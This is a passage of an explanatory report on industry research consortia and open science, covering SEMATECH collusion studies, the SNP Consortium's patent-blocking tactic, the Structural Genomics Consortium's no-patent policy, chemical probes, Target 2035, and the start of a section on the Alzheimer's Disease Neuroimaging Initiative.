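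Members of these ventures benefited more from the research of technologically similar companies, and could reduce their own research as a result. Competitors' research also harmed members less than it harmed other firms. Apart from these two effects, membership had no measurable effect on a firm's value. A consortium should help its members benefit from other firms' research, but the reduced harm from competitors is harder to interpret. Members might have been less exposed to competition either because their joint research made them stronger or because they had quietly agreed to compete less.

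Economists have tested in two ways whether members of research ventures collude. Tomaso Duso, Lars-Hendrik Röller and Jo Seldeslachts (2014) examined how firms' market shares changed after they joined a venture. Better technology should help members win customers, while firms that collude sell less to keep prices up and so tend to lose market share to outsiders. The economists found that members' market shares fell on average when the members competed in the same product market, as would happen if they colluded. Joint research that failed, or that kept good engineers away from their normal work, might also reduce firms' market share.

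Sovinsky, in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, used two changes in US Justice Department policy to test whether firms joined research ventures to collude. In 1993 the department made it much easier for a company to escape prosecution by confessing to price fixing, but only the first company to confess received full protection. In 1994 it offered similar protection to individuals. These changes made collusion riskier, because each cartel member had more reason to fear that another would confess first. They did not make joint research any less useful, so if firms joined ventures only for the research, they should have kept joining at the same rate.

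Sovinsky estimated that the probability of joining a venture fell by 41 per cent among computer and chip makers, 34 per cent in telecommunications and 33 per cent in oil refining. The size of the drop depended heavily on the market definition, ranging from 21 to 90 per cent for computer and chip makers. The drop came even though Congress had extended the Act's protection to joint production in 1993, which should have encouraged more ventures.

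This is good evidence that antitrust risk affects who joins, but weaker evidence that the ventures were fixing prices. Honest companies may also have become more careful about meeting their competitors once an employee who suspected collusion could go to the government. Other things changed in these years, including the rules for American telephone companies in 1996. Sovinsky claims only that the results are consistent with collusion.

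Some companies that did research together have also formed cartels. Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty to fixing the price of memory chips and paid more than $732 million in fines. Micron also took part but avoided a criminal fine by cooperating. Sovinsky notes that these companies had taken part in research ventures, including SEMATECH. That does not show that they discussed prices there, and Micron had left SEMATECH in 1992.

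### Selection bias and imperfect measures

All these comparisons face the problem that firms choose whether to join. Before SEMATECH existed, its future members were already spending a larger share of their sales revenue on research than other chip companies. Banal-Estañol and colleagues found that larger firms and those with more patents were more likely to join a research venture. If such firms later do well, the consortium may have had nothing to do with it.

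Most of these studies compared each firm with its own past, which removes the effect of lasting differences between firms. But this does not help if a firm joins because its plans have changed. A company that has decided to move into robotics will probably join a robotics consortium and file more robotics patents, and it might have filed just as many without the consortium.

Selection and spillovers can both make a consortium's benefit look smaller than it is. Banal-Estañol and colleagues found that firms with unmeasured advantages on the stock market were less likely to join, so a simple comparison of members with non-members would have understated the benefit. If a consortium improves a machine that every chip maker can buy, members and non-members gain equally, so comparing them shows no effect. SEMATECH moved towards this situation in 1991, when it let suppliers sell to everyone.

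Research spending is a poor measure of success because it can fall when firms work more efficiently or when they try less hard. Patents are closer to what consortia are meant to produce, but companies keep many manufacturing improvements secret, and some patents are worth far more than others. Patent counts would also miss most of what the SNP Consortium achieved by publishing its map.

Given these problems, the SEMATECH evidence shows little more than that members probably cut their research spending, by an unknown amount. The Japanese evidence is stronger because it covers many consortia and often the same firm in several of them. Branstetter and Sakakibara could therefore compare how a firm did in different consortia, which removes much of the difference between strong and weak firms. They still found a benefit from technological closeness when they also compared members of the same consortium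 with each other. They could not make that last comparison for basic research, because every member of a consortium had the same basic research score.

The harm from product rivalry was less consistent, perhaps because firms had already acted to limit it. Competitors can avoid joint projects where they would have to reveal too much, or hand the work to outsiders, as Majewski found in the United States. The projects they do carry out together would then show less harm than the models predict.

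## Drug companies keep human genetic data unpatented, 1994 to 2001

In the early 1990s, large drug companies found that they might have to pay for gene sequences they had expected to get free, because small genomics firms had begun to patent the sequences or sell access to them. A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for making a protein, and researchers sequence it by reading the order of its chemical letters. Drug companies wanted these sequences because many of the proteins could be drug targets. Some drug companies responded to the genomics firms by paying outside laboratories to publish the same kind of information.

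### Patents on pieces of genes

*The commercial roots of the genomic commons* (Sturdy, 2025) traces the dispute to a method that the biologist Craig Venter devised at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1991. Cells copy the genes they are using into messenger molecules, which researchers can convert back into DNA. Venter read only 300 to 500 letters of each DNA copy, enough to tell one gene from another. Biologists call such a fragment an expressed sequence tag (EST). With automatic machines, Venter could produce almost 100 ESTs a day without knowing what any of the genes did.

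The NIH applied for patents on 337 gene fragments in June 1991 and on another 2,375 in February 1992. It also claimed the whole gene that each fragment came from, although nobody had sequenced those genes. According to the National Academies, the patent office refused because the function of the DNA was unknown. The NIH gave up in early 1994.

Private firms kept applying for patents on genetic sequences. Venter had left the NIH in 1992 to run a research institute with $70 million of venture capital, and the rights to its patents went to a partner company, Human Genome Sciences. By early 1994 that company had applied for patents on 9,900 sequences, and its competitor Incyte said it had done so for 40,000 more.

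Drug companies feared that they would have to negotiate with many patent owners before they could sell a product. For example, a company studying diabetes might find that five genes matter and that three firms hold patents on them. Each firm could refuse a licence or demand a share of sales, and the company might not know which licences it needed until it had paid for the research. In 1998 the law professors Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg called this problem the "anticommons", in which a resource is underused because too many owners can block its use.

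Some drug companies made deals with genomics firms. In May 1993 SmithKline Beecham agreed to pay $125 million for exclusive access to Human Genome Sciences' collection of genetic data, and ten months later Hoffmann-La Roche put $70 million into a collaboration with Millennium.

### The Merck Gene Index

Merck took the opposite approach in September 1994, when it announced that it would pay Washington University in St. Louis and other laboratories to sequence gene fragments and put them in public databases such as GenBank, which the NIH runs. The initial $10 million was less than a tenth of what SmithKline Beecham had agreed to pay. According to BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, the project had deposited 366,592 sequences after about two years, which its organisers thought represented 50,605 genes. Humans turned out to have far fewer genes than that, so many of the fragments must have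 come from different parts of the same gene.

Alan Williamson, the Merck executive who designed the project, argued that research tools were generally "pre-competitive" for drug companies. Merck planned to make its money from drugs, so it lost little by giving rivals the sequences. Eisenberg (2000) adds in *Genomics in the public domain* that free data let university scientists do much of the next stage of research with public money, which could lead to new drugs sooner.

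Merck also had less to lose than the leading genomics firms. At least two of them had a large head start in collecting fragments, and Eisenberg notes that companies that are behind in such races often praise the public domain. Merck may have hoped that publishing the fragments would prevent others from patenting the full genes, but by 2000 Eisenberg thought this unlikely to work. BioCentury's *Merck's move met with disdain* (1994) reported that the genomics firms thought Merck was too late to do much damage to their patent positions.

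### Ten drug companies and a charity

The next dispute was over SNPs, the single-letter differences between people's DNA. In July 1997 Abbott Laboratories announced that it would invest up to $45 million in Genset, a French firm, to build two private SNP databases and patent the most promising SNPs. That September Williamson led a discussion of the threat at an advisory council to the American genome programme, and the council resolved to create a public collection. Francis Collins, who directed the NIH's genome institute, suggested that companies and public funders could pay for it together.

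The SNP Consortium was announced on 15 April 1999, after more than a year of talks, according to Pink Sheet's *Consortium Commits 10 Companies To Publicize SNP Results*. Its ten drug company members were AstraZeneca, Aventis, Bayer, Bristol-Myers Squibb, Glaxo Wellcome, Hoffmann-La Roche, Novartis, Pfizer, Searle and SmithKline Beecham. IBM, Motorola and the laboratory supplier Amersham Pharmacia Biotech also joined. Merck is not on the list, although Williamson had helped start the discussions. SmithKline Beecham and Roche had earlier bought into private gene collections, so a company could support the project without opposing private genetic data on principle.

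The ten drug companies together contributed $30 million of the planned $45 million, and the Wellcome Trust presumably paid most of the rest. The trust had reason to want the data public, having sponsored the 1996 meeting in Bermuda at which the large laboratories of the Human Genome Project agreed to make their sequences freely available. Its fortune came from shares in the drug company that later became part of Glaxo Wellcome, but Ballantyne and Nelki (2007), in *IP Management Policy*, describe the trust as entirely independent of that company's successor.

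The consortium aimed for 300,000 SNPs, spread evenly across the genome, in two years. By the end of 2001 it had released more than four times that number, and it eventually reached 1.8 million, according to *Openness as infrastructure*. The paper puts total contributions at more than $50 million, mostly from companies.

The members had another reason to publish. They hoped to develop drugs for patients with particular genetic variants, and regulators would want reliable tests to identify those patients. The companies expected approval to be easier if the tests used public SNPs that other scientists could check.

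### Using patent applications to prevent patents

The simplest defence against other people's patents is to publish a discovery at once. This adds it to the "prior art", roughly what was on record before a later invention. The Human Genome Project's laboratories did this, posting new sequences within 24 hours.

Eisenberg explains how quick publication can backfire. If a university publishes half of a gene and a company has secretly sequenced the other half, the company can combine them and apply for a patent on the whole. The SNP Consortium had a similar worry about SNPs that it had found but not yet mapped to their place in the genome. It thought that releasing them early would help other people patent them, so it held them back for about three months and protected them in the meantime through the patent system:

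1. When researchers identified new SNPs, the consortium filed a US patent application describing them.
2. They mapped the SNPs while the application was still secret.
3. The consortium released the mapped SNPs in quarterly batches.
4. It converted the application into a "statutory invention registration". This meant giving up the right to a patent, and in return the patent office published the application without examining it.

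The registration counted as prior art from the day the consortium filed it, even though the public could not read it until later. Suppose the consortium filed on 1 March and released the SNP on 1 June, while a genomics firm discovered the same SNP on 1 April. The March filing could defeat the firm's patent claim, although the June release came too late to do so. If the firm had discovered the SNP in February, the filing would not have defeated its claim, because American law at the time favoured the first person to invent something.

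The consortium had to convert its patent applications to get them published. At the time, the American patent office published an application only when it granted the patent, so an abandoned one would have stayed secret. People often describe the tactic as filing applications and then abandoning them, but abandonment alone would have achieved little.

The delay also left competitors unsure which SNPs were still worth patenting, but it meant that scientists who needed an SNP immediately could get it only from a private collection. The International HapMap Project, a later public catalogue of human genetic variation, tried a licence instead. According to KEI (2025), a non-profit that works on intellectual property, users at first had to register and promise not to seek patents on the data. That promise bound only the people who made it, whereas the consortium's filings worked against anyone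 seeking a patent and placed no restrictions on how people used the map.

The number of patents the consortium prevented is hard to estimate because the rules were also changing. In October 1998 the patent office granted Incyte a patent on gene fragments. Scientists protested, and Williamson cited the Merck Gene Index as evidence that industry also opposed such patents. In 2001 the office adopted stricter guidelines that required a "substantial" use, which in practice meant knowing something about what the gene did. An appeals court confirmed this approach in 2005, when it rejected Monsanto's claim to fragments of maize genes. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that nobody could patent a natural gene merely by isolating it. Some patents on SNPs would probably have failed under these rules even without the consortium. By 2005, though, even the consortium's most confident commercial competitors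 had conceded that they might as well publish their own SNPs.

Sturdy argues that the companies acted to preserve their power over smaller biotechnology firms, and that later admirers of open genetic data have tended to forget this. The companies' record on patents is consistent with this argument. In the 1960s and 1970s they had refused to work with government-owned inventions without exclusive rights. They changed their minds about research inputs when other firms threatened to own those inputs, but kept patenting their drugs. The Structural Genomics Consortium later took the SNP Consortium as its model.

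### Whether open data leads to more research

Supporters of open data usually argue that more people will build on it. Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, tested this on genes that Celera, a company led by Venter, had sequenced before the Human Genome Project reached them. Celera published a draft of the genome in February 2001 and then stopped sequencing. The public project continued and had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft by 2003, so for up to two years scientists could get the sequences of some genes only from Celera.

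Celera protected these genes by contract. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research if they agreed not to pass it on. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, more than each had paid in total for the SNP map. Any company that wanted to sell a product based on one of the genes also had to negotiate a licence.

Williams compared 1,682 Celera genes with 2,851 other genes that the public project sequenced in 2001:

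| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of publications, 2001 to 2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Share with at least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| Share with a well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Share used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

These gaps arose partly because the public project had prioritised genes of known medical interest, such as the one for Huntington's disease, which left Celera with less promising genes on average. After accounting for how much scientists had published about each gene before 2001, and using other tests, Williams estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 per cent.

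One of these other tests followed the same genes over time. Each gene had about 0.11 more publications a year, on average, after Celera's restrictions ended, a large increase given that the average gene had 0.24 a year. Another test compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project sequenced in 2002 with the 635 it sequenced in 2003. Earlier research did not predict which genes were sequenced later. Scientists were soon publishing at similar rates on both groups, but for years afterwards they knew of fewer links to traits and diseases for the genes released in 2003. The results were consistent with a permanent loss of one year's research.

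Some scientists may have worked on other genes instead, in which case the loss to research as a whole was smaller. Celera may also have sped up the sequencing of the whole genome, since the public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera announced its plans. The study is good evidence that Celera's restrictions held back work on the genes they covered, but it does not show whether medicine would have been better off without Celera.

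In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) found that gene patents, by contrast, had no important effect on average on later research or commercial investment. They matched the gene sequences in American patent applications to later research and investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented, so comparing them with unpatented genes would have been misleading. They instead compared genes in successful and unsuccessful applications. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, which makes an application's success partly a matter of luck.

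Both results can be true because gene patents and Celera's contracts restricted different things. A patent discloses the sequence, so other scientists can read it and start work, even if a company needs a licence to sell a product. Scientists had to accept Celera's terms before they could see its data, and one told Williams that it was unclear whether the terms allowed sharing the data with graduate students. A company seeking a licence also had to describe its idea to Celera, which was developing its own products and might have copied the idea.

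Williams compared Celera's genes with genes that were free to use, while Sampat and Williams compared patented genes with genes whose patent applications had failed. If the mere possibility of a patent discouraged work on both groups in the second comparison, that comparison would not detect the effect. An average can also hide serious individual cases. Myriad Genetics, for example, used its patents on two genes linked to breast cancer to order clinics and researchers to stop working with those genes.

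Neither study covered SNPs, but together they suggest that the SNP Consortium helped research more by giving every laboratory the map without requiring a contract than by preventing patents. Preventing patents could still have saved its members licence fees, even if those fees would not have slowed research.

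## The Structural Genomics Consortium and research without patents, 2003 to 2026

After the SNP Consortium, some of the same people tried its approach on proteins. Most drugs fit into a pocket on their target protein, so a chemist who knows the protein's structure (the position of each atom) can design a molecule to fit. The Structural Genomics Consortium's *How did the SGC get formed?* traces the idea to 1999, when Rob Cooke of Glaxo Wellcome asked other drug companies whether they should work out protein structures together. The Wellcome Trust joined the talks in 2000, and Alan Williamson, who had designed the Merck Gene Index, helped with the business plan.

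The Structural Genomics Consortium started in 2003 with about $95 million from GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), the Wellcome Trust and Canadian funders. Its chief executive, Aled Edwards, began with one colleague and empty laboratories, as he told Donner in a 2014 interview, *A conversation with Aled Edwards*. The funders wanted 350 human protein structures by mid-2007, all from a list they supplied, and the consortium delivered 465. It then promised 650 more by 2011 and delivered 692.

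### What members get for their money

A company joins by donating €5 million, according to the Structural Genomics Consortium's *FAQ for Non-Scientists*. Nine companies, including Pfizer, Bayer and Takeda, were members in the 2020 to 2025 funding phase, so each paid about €1 million a year. In return, a member can nominate proteins for study, work on joint projects, place its own scientists in the laboratories, and propose a board director and members of the scientific committees. It doesn't get the results earlier than its rivals.

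Nominating a protein can reveal which diseases a company is working on. *Open data partnerships between firms and universities* (Perkmann and Schildt, 2015) describes how the consortium reduces this risk through "mediated revealing". Companies tell the consortium what they want to know, and it takes on the problem in its own name. By 2008 its target list had about 2,000 human proteins, according to *International consortium encourages collaboration* (Murdy, 2008). A rival who found a protein on a list that long would learn little about which company wanted it.

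The consortium's open science policy sets no period of secrecy for nominations, but it requires scientists to announce the general aims of each project at the start. The subject therefore becomes public even if the company's interest in it stays private. Similarly, when Oxford University invited outside scientists to nominate proteins, it promised not to pass on the scientists' details without consent but reserved the right to publish the list of nominated genes.

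The consortium is a British charity with its head office in Toronto. It began with laboratories at the universities of Oxford and Toronto, and soon added one at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm. The consortium's *About SGC* lists Toronto, Karolinska, McGill, University College London, Frankfurt, North Carolina and Campinas in Brazil. About 250 scientists work in the network. The consortium does not let universities use its grants for overheads, the general costs of buildings and administration.

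Edwards told Donner that most consortia bring together professors with their own research plans, whereas the Structural Genomics Consortium hires scientists to do its work. Managers can choose projects without consensus, and people lose their jobs if the consortium misses its targets. SEMATECH, by contrast, had relied heavily on staff assigned by its members.

The consortium's scientists put each structure in the Protein Data Bank, a free public database, as soon as they have solved it. The consortium forbids them to hold a structure back for a patent or even for a journal article (Sá and Tamtik, 2011, *Structural genomics and the organisation of open science*). Other centres followed a looser international agreement from 2001, which let them delay releasing some supporting data for up to six months while they considered a patent.

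### The open science policy

The consortium adopted its no-patent policy in 2006, according to Walter (2019), in *Forgoing Patents, Open Science Firm Aims to Accelerate Drug Discovery*. The version in the Structural Genomics Consortium's *Open Science Policy*, which the board reviewed in June 2020, has these main clauses:

- **Purpose.** Every project must aim to put research tools or knowledge in the public domain. Scientists and their collaborators announce its aims and expected results on the consortium's website before they begin.
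- **Patents.** The consortium and its scientists may not apply for patents on the results of a project, and they may not let a collaborator restrict the use of those results in research.
- **Data.** Once they have disclosed a result, they must promptly release the supporting data and methods through free public databases, while obeying privacy rules.
- **Materials.** They must make reasonable efforts to keep the data free and to supply physical materials at a reasonable cost.
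- **Other work.** Scientists must follow the policy in all their research, including projects that the consortium does not fund, for as long as they hold a consortium post, use its name or receive its money.
- **Conflicts.** A scientist who wants to take on work that breaks the policy must ask first. If the board or its committee refuses, the scientist must turn down the work or leave the consortium.
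- **Outside research.** Members, universities and collaborators may use the published results in their own separate research and patent what they invent there.
- **Enforcement.** The consortium must make sure that its agreements with universities fit the policy, and the board reviews the policy every four years.

The clause on other work is the strictest. Without it, a chemist could publish an ordinary molecule through the consortium and save the best ideas for a start-up. But it also requires university scientists to give up patenting altogether to take part, which may deter some of the people the consortium would like to hire.

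The clause on outside research separates shared work from private work. Suppose the consortium publishes a molecule that blocks a protein in tumour cells but breaks down within minutes in the body. A company can alter the molecule so that it lasts long enough to be a medicine, then patent the new version. A rival can develop and patent a different version. Neither can patent the original or stop university scientists from using it.

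### Why companies pay for results their rivals get free

Edwards admitted to Donner that there was some truth in the free-rider argument. GSK, Novartis and Eli Lilly helped fund the consortium at earlier stages but were not among its nine members in the 2020 to 2025 phase, though they could still use everything it published.

Companies that stay can influence what the consortium studies. Sá and Tamtik conclude that companies pay for this influence, since they get no privileged access to the discoveries. The SNP Consortium could not offer the same benefit, because a map of the whole genome is much the same whoever pays for it. Scientists solve protein structures one at a time and have to decide which to do first, so a company interested in an obscure protein may wait many years if it leaves the choice to others.

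Members can also learn from the work before publication. A company chemist who has spent months on a joint project knows which experiments failed and how to handle the protein. The consortium releases its results to everyone at once, but a company that took part is better prepared to use them.

Members also share the cost of research. Even without public money, nine members paying €5 million each would raise €45 million, so each would get research worth nine times its contribution. Edwards claimed that a dollar spent through the consortium and its network buys $10 of research or more. That overstates the gain to any one company, because it would never have paid to study many of the proteins. But studying unfamiliar proteins is risky, and sharing the cost lets a company find out cheaply which ones deserve a project of its own.

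Companies save time on contracts too. A company that wants to use a university's molecule normally has to negotiate with the university's technology transfer office over who will own any inventions. The consortium can usually skip these talks because there are no patents to divide. Edwards said the public funders also help, because many scientists would refuse to collaborate so freely with a body funded only by drug companies.

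### From protein structures to chemical probes

The consortium began making small molecules to help it solve protein structures. To see a protein's atoms, scientists usually crystallize the protein and shine X-rays through the crystal, but many proteins are too unstable to crystallize. A small molecule that binds to the protein can stabilize it. The funders were paying only for structures, so in 2004 Edwards justified building a collection of small molecules by arguing that it would lead to more structures.

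Molecules like these could also serve as chemical probes. If blocking a protein makes a diseased cell recover, for example, the protein may be a good drug target. In 2009 the consortium proposed making probes for anyone to use, and GSK agreed to work with it on proteins that help control which genes a cell switches on. In slides from 2010, the consortium described this as moving the precompetitive boundary, because companies had usually kept such molecules to themselves.

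A poor probe can mislead scientists for years. If it also blocks a second protein, they may credit the first with an effect that it does not have. The consortium therefore set three main criteria for a probe:

1. It must act on its target at a concentration below 100 nanomolar, which shows that it binds tightly.
2. It must be at least 30 times weaker against other proteins in the same family.
3. It must have a clear effect on the target inside living cells at a concentration of no more than 1 micromolar, or 1,000 nanomolar.

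For example, a molecule that blocks its target at 50 nanomolar passes the first test. If it also blocks a related protein at 200 nanomolar, it fails the second, because it is only four times weaker against that protein. Scientists also try to supply a control, a nearly identical molecule that does not block the target. If both molecules have the same effect on a cell, blocking the target is probably not the cause.

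A probe does not have to be safe to swallow or last long in the body, so a company can share one before doing most of the work of making a drug. Each probe still cost more than $2 million to make, according to Edwards. The consortium sent out more than 1,500 samples in 2013.

The SGC tried to work mainly on neglected proteins, since popular ones already attracted ample funding. For proteins that were not ready for a probe, it later developed a cheaper package of purified protein, tests and structural data. *The SGC beyond structural genomics* presents this package as a missing link between genetics and useful molecules.

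Drug companies also gave away probes they had made themselves. *Donated chemical probes for open science* (Müller, Ackloo and colleagues, 2018) describes a scheme in which seven companies released molecules along with their data and controls. By June 2026 the consortium had developed more than 200 new probes with its partners, and companies and universities had donated more than 140 others, according to its *SGC Backgrounder* (2026).

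### JQ1 and the drugs that followed

The best-known molecule from this work is JQ1, which James Bradner's laboratory at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston developed with consortium scientists in Oxford and published in 2010. JQ1 blocks the BET proteins, which help switch genes on, and it slowed a rare and aggressive cancer in mice. Bradner's laboratory sent samples to scientists around the world, who soon reported effects on leukaemia and other diseases.

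Bradner also helped found a company, Tensha Therapeutics, to develop a drug based on this research. Tensha raised $15 million, according to de Vrueh and Crommelin (2017), in *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships*. In 2016 Roche bought it for $115 million and agreed to pay up to $420 million more if the drug did well. Several other companies tested their own BET inhibitors in patients.

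Supporters of open science often cite JQ1, but its development involved patents. Its designers started from a molecule in a Japanese company's patent application. Dana-Farber then applied for patents on molecules in the same family, and Tensha licensed the rights. GSK had discovered its own BET inhibitor, which it published later in 2010, so at least one large company would have entered the field anyway.

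Sharing JQ1 probably made the biggest difference in universities, where many groups could study BET proteins in different diseases without signing a contract. Their work gave companies more reasons to run trials of drugs that block these proteins. But side effects such as a loss of blood platelets hindered the drugs' development, and regulators had not approved any of them by the end of 2024.

### What evaluators found

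The most detailed evaluation, commissioned by the consortium itself, came from the research institute RAND Europe and Canada's Institute on Governance in 2014. RAND Europe's *Evaluation of the Structural Genomics Consortium* draws on several methods, including interviews with people who worked with or funded the consortium. Most interviewees welcomed open access, and many investors valued the reliability of the research and saw the consortium as a way to reduce the risk of entering new areas of science.

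According to the evaluation figures reported by De Vrueh and Crommelin, by 2013 the consortium had produced 1,195 protein structures, 17 chemical probes and similar compounds, and 98 antibodies, which scientists use to detect proteins. It had also published 452 papers, worked with more than 500 scientists and trained more than 300.

The evaluators found it much harder to estimate the economic benefit. They put revenue from related products at more than 60 million Canadian dollars, but this depended on several assumptions. A second spin-off company estimated that it could save $1 billion in research costs by helping scientists find antibodies that work, but this is weak evidence because the company was assessing its own potential. The evaluators also warned that it is difficult to credit the consortium with any one result because research builds on many sources.

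Other studies provide little of the missing evidence. *The economic impact of open science*, a review of research across many fields, found only two studies on the economic effect of sharing research methods openly. One was Lee's case study of a consortium project with GSK that designed a molecule in 11 months. A single project cannot show how long the same work would have taken in private.

Walter's article credits the consortium's science with more than 40 clinical trials and about ten new companies, but does not explain how they were counted or how many would have happened without the consortium. Nobody has compared the consortium's proteins with similar ones it did not study, as Williams did for Celera's genes. The record shows that the consortium met its targets and that scientists use its tools, but not how many additional medicines will result.

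### Who benefits, and who pays for the next five years

Some academics complained at first that the consortium was, in Edwards's words, "doing industry's business with the public purse". Others saw it as a factory that took money from more original research. Structural biologists outside the consortium questioned whether anyone needed so many protein structures. Its focus on neglected proteins partly answers these criticisms, because ordinary grants seldom pay for work on them.

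The complaint about public money is harder to dismiss, because taxpayers may help to pay for a probe and then pay a high price for a patented drug developed from it. Anyone can use a probe, but few organisations apart from drug companies can turn one into a medicine, and the open science policy does not limit what they charge for it. The consortium argues that patients gain if better-chosen targets lead to more drugs, and that several companies can compete to make them because nobody owns the starting point.

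The consortium's open research also depends on repeated fundraising, with each round covering four or five years. Edwards told Donner that governments asked why they should pay if industry found the work valuable, while companies asked why they should pay for basic science. In 2011 the consortium raised $48.9 million as Eli Lilly and Pfizer joined, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *SGC provides funding of US$49m to support drug discovery*. In 2014 its only public funders were the governments of Canada and Ontario. Since then it has found more public funders, and new companies have replaced those that left. It has also worked with patient charities, and *Accelerating target discovery using pre-competitive open science* (Low, Bountra and Lee, 2016) describes its partnership with one of them, Myeloma UK.

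### Developing drugs without patents

Companies are reluctant to pay for trials of a drug that anyone can copy, so most would patent a new version of an open molecule first. Edwards and several colleagues launched M4K Pharma (Medicines for Kids) in 2017 to show that a company could do without a patent.

M4K is looking for a drug against diffuse intrinsic pontine glioma, a fatal brain tumour in children. About a quarter of these tumours have a mutation that makes a protein called ALK2 overactive, so a molecule that blocks ALK2 might help. *Ideation and implementation of an open science drug discovery business model* (Morgan, Roberts and colleagues, 2018) describes how the company plans to make such a drug commercially viable.

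Their plan relies on regulatory exclusivity. A manufacturer of generic drugs normally avoids repeating the original trials by relying on the first company's data. Regulators refuse to allow this for several years after they approve a new drug, whether or not it has a patent. For rare diseases, many of them also refuse to approve a competitor's version of the same drug for the same disease, even if the competitor has run its own trials. The periods differ by market:

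| | New drug for a common disease (years) | M4K's planned drug for a rare childhood cancer (years) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 7.5 |
| European Union | 10 | 12 |
| Canada | 8 | 8.5 |
| Japan | 8 | 10 |

An American drug patent typically has about 11 or 12 years left when the drug reaches the market, because companies apply for it long before the trials end. Regulatory exclusivity therefore compares well with a patent in Europe, but in the United States it is much shorter than a patent, particularly for common diseases. Still, exclusivity costs almost nothing to obtain, and it starts only on approval, so slow trials do not use it up.

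Morgan and colleagues point to at least 26 new drugs that companies brought to the American market with this kind of protection and no listed patent. Some, such as the schizophrenia drug clozapine, had already been sold in Europe for years. These cases show that exclusivity can persuade a company to bring a drug to a new market, but not that it would pay for all the research.

M4K also tries to reassure donors that nobody will get rich from their help. A charity, the Agora Open Science Trust, owns all its shares, and its staff, scientists and funders receive no royalties. M4K intends to license its trial data to a manufacturer that accepts limits on the price. It will publish the data but keep the private right to seek approval with them, by requiring users to agree not to submit them to a regulator without its permission.

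Contract research companies have given M4K free laboratory work. In 2019 Edwards announced a sister company, which works on diseases such as Parkinson's and posts its monthly scientific meetings on YouTube. But when Morgan and colleagues published the plan, M4K was still looking for a suitable molecule, and paying for large trials later would be the hardest part. A rare childhood cancer is also a favourable case, because the trials are small, the exclusivity is long and charities are willing to help.

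### Target 2035 and the CACHE contests

The consortium's largest current project is Target 2035, which it leads with scientists from companies, universities and charities. The original aim was a probe or similar tool for every human protein by 2035. In the 2026 backgrounder, the aim is tools for "most human proteins", which is still ambitious. Humans have more than 20,000 proteins, so probes for all of them, at $2 million each, would cost over $40 billion. Drug developers had successfully targeted fewer than 5 per cent of human proteins by 2022, according to a progress report, *Target 2035*.

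The planners hope that machine learning will make probes much cheaper. The first step in making a probe is to find a hit, a molecule that binds to the protein at all, which chemists then improve. A model that could predict hits would spare laboratories most of this search, but public data for training one, showing which molecules bind to which proteins, are scarce. *Protein-ligand data at scale to support machine learning* (2025) sets out a plan to create such data. It has 78 authors from 30 organisations, and Edwards and Dafydd Owen of Pfizer led the work.

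The consortium and its partners plan to test more than 2,000 proteins in two ways. In one, chemists attach a DNA tag to each molecule in a huge collection, mix the collection with a protein, wash away whatever does not stick and read the tags on the rest. In the other, they mix the protein with untagged molecules and weigh the ones that stick to identify them. They will also publish negative results, which companies and universities rarely do, because these are needed to train a model to predict what does not bind.

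A free online platform called AIRCHECK will hold the data. Outside laboratories can send in purified proteins for testing and receive any confirmed hits, as long as they let the consortium share the results. The consortium has a similar but larger arrangement with its members, who contribute money instead of proteins.

The CACHE contests (Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments) test methods for predicting which molecules will bind to a protein. Teams choose molecules, which a laboratory buys and tests, and then use the results to pick a second, improved set. CACHE publishes the molecules and the measurements, so a company cannot hide its failed predictions.

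In the first contest, which began in 2022, teams looked for molecules that bind to a part of LRRK2, a protein linked to Parkinson's disease. None were known. The 23 teams proposed 1,955 molecules, and 73, or about 4 per cent, seemed to bind in the first test. After the second round, the organisers confirmed seven different types of molecule. The best bound at 18 micromolar, which is 180 times too weak for a probe. Teams using machine learning did about as well as those that simulated fitting vast numbers of molecules into the protein one by one. AI has improved greatly since then, so this result shows more about how difficult the target is than about what current models can do.

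By June 2026 CACHE had joined a larger consortium called BEACON, along with three other groups that test scientific predictions. Supporters of the Target 2035 work included the Gates Foundation, the Michael J. Fox Foundation, the US National Institutes of Health, and Canadian and Brazilian public funders. The Innovative Health Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and industry, also pays for some of it, including a project called LIGAND-AI.

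In September 2026 the consortium announced a new site at the University of Melbourne, and in November it announced another in Leicester, England. The Leicester scientists will remove the gene for a target protein from cells, then test AI-designed molecules on those cells. If a molecule still affects them, it must be acting on something other than the target.

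## Shared patient data and clinical trial tools, 2004 to 2026

A company with a good target and a promising molecule still has to show that the drug helps patients. Suppose two companies are testing different drugs for Alzheimer's disease. Each needs a measure of patients' decline that regulators will accept. Each also needs to know how fast patients decline without the drug to decide how many people to recruit and how long to follow them. Both need hospitals whose staff give the same tests and use their scanners in the same way. To combine their records with anyone else's, they need to have recorded the same things in the same format. The companies can share all of this without revealing much about their drugs.

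### The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative

In the early 2000s, doctors diagnosed Alzheimer's almost entirely by examining and questioning patients, so drug trials could enroll people who had other kinds of dementia. Travaglia and Hoffmann (2024), in *Data sharing as the foundation of discovery*, cite a failed phase III trial in which this was true of more than one in five patients. A drug aimed at Alzheimer's would probably not have helped those patients, so including them made any benefit to the others harder to see. Companies also tracked the disease with questionnaires, which were too imprecise to show whether a drug was slowing it.

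The National Institute on Aging, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), launched the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) in 2004 to find out whether brain scans and other biomarkers could track the disease better than existing measures. It had a planned budget of $60 million over five years. Pfizer, Merck, Eli Lilly and other companies and charities promised about a third of that through the Foundation for the NIH, a non-profit that Congress established. Researchers at about 50 sites in the United States and Canada would follow 400 people with mild memory problems, 200 with early Alzheimer's and 200 healthy people. They would repeatedly scan, test and take samples from all the participants, using the same methods at every site. Because ADNI was not testing a drug, companies did not have to disclose anything about their own drugs.

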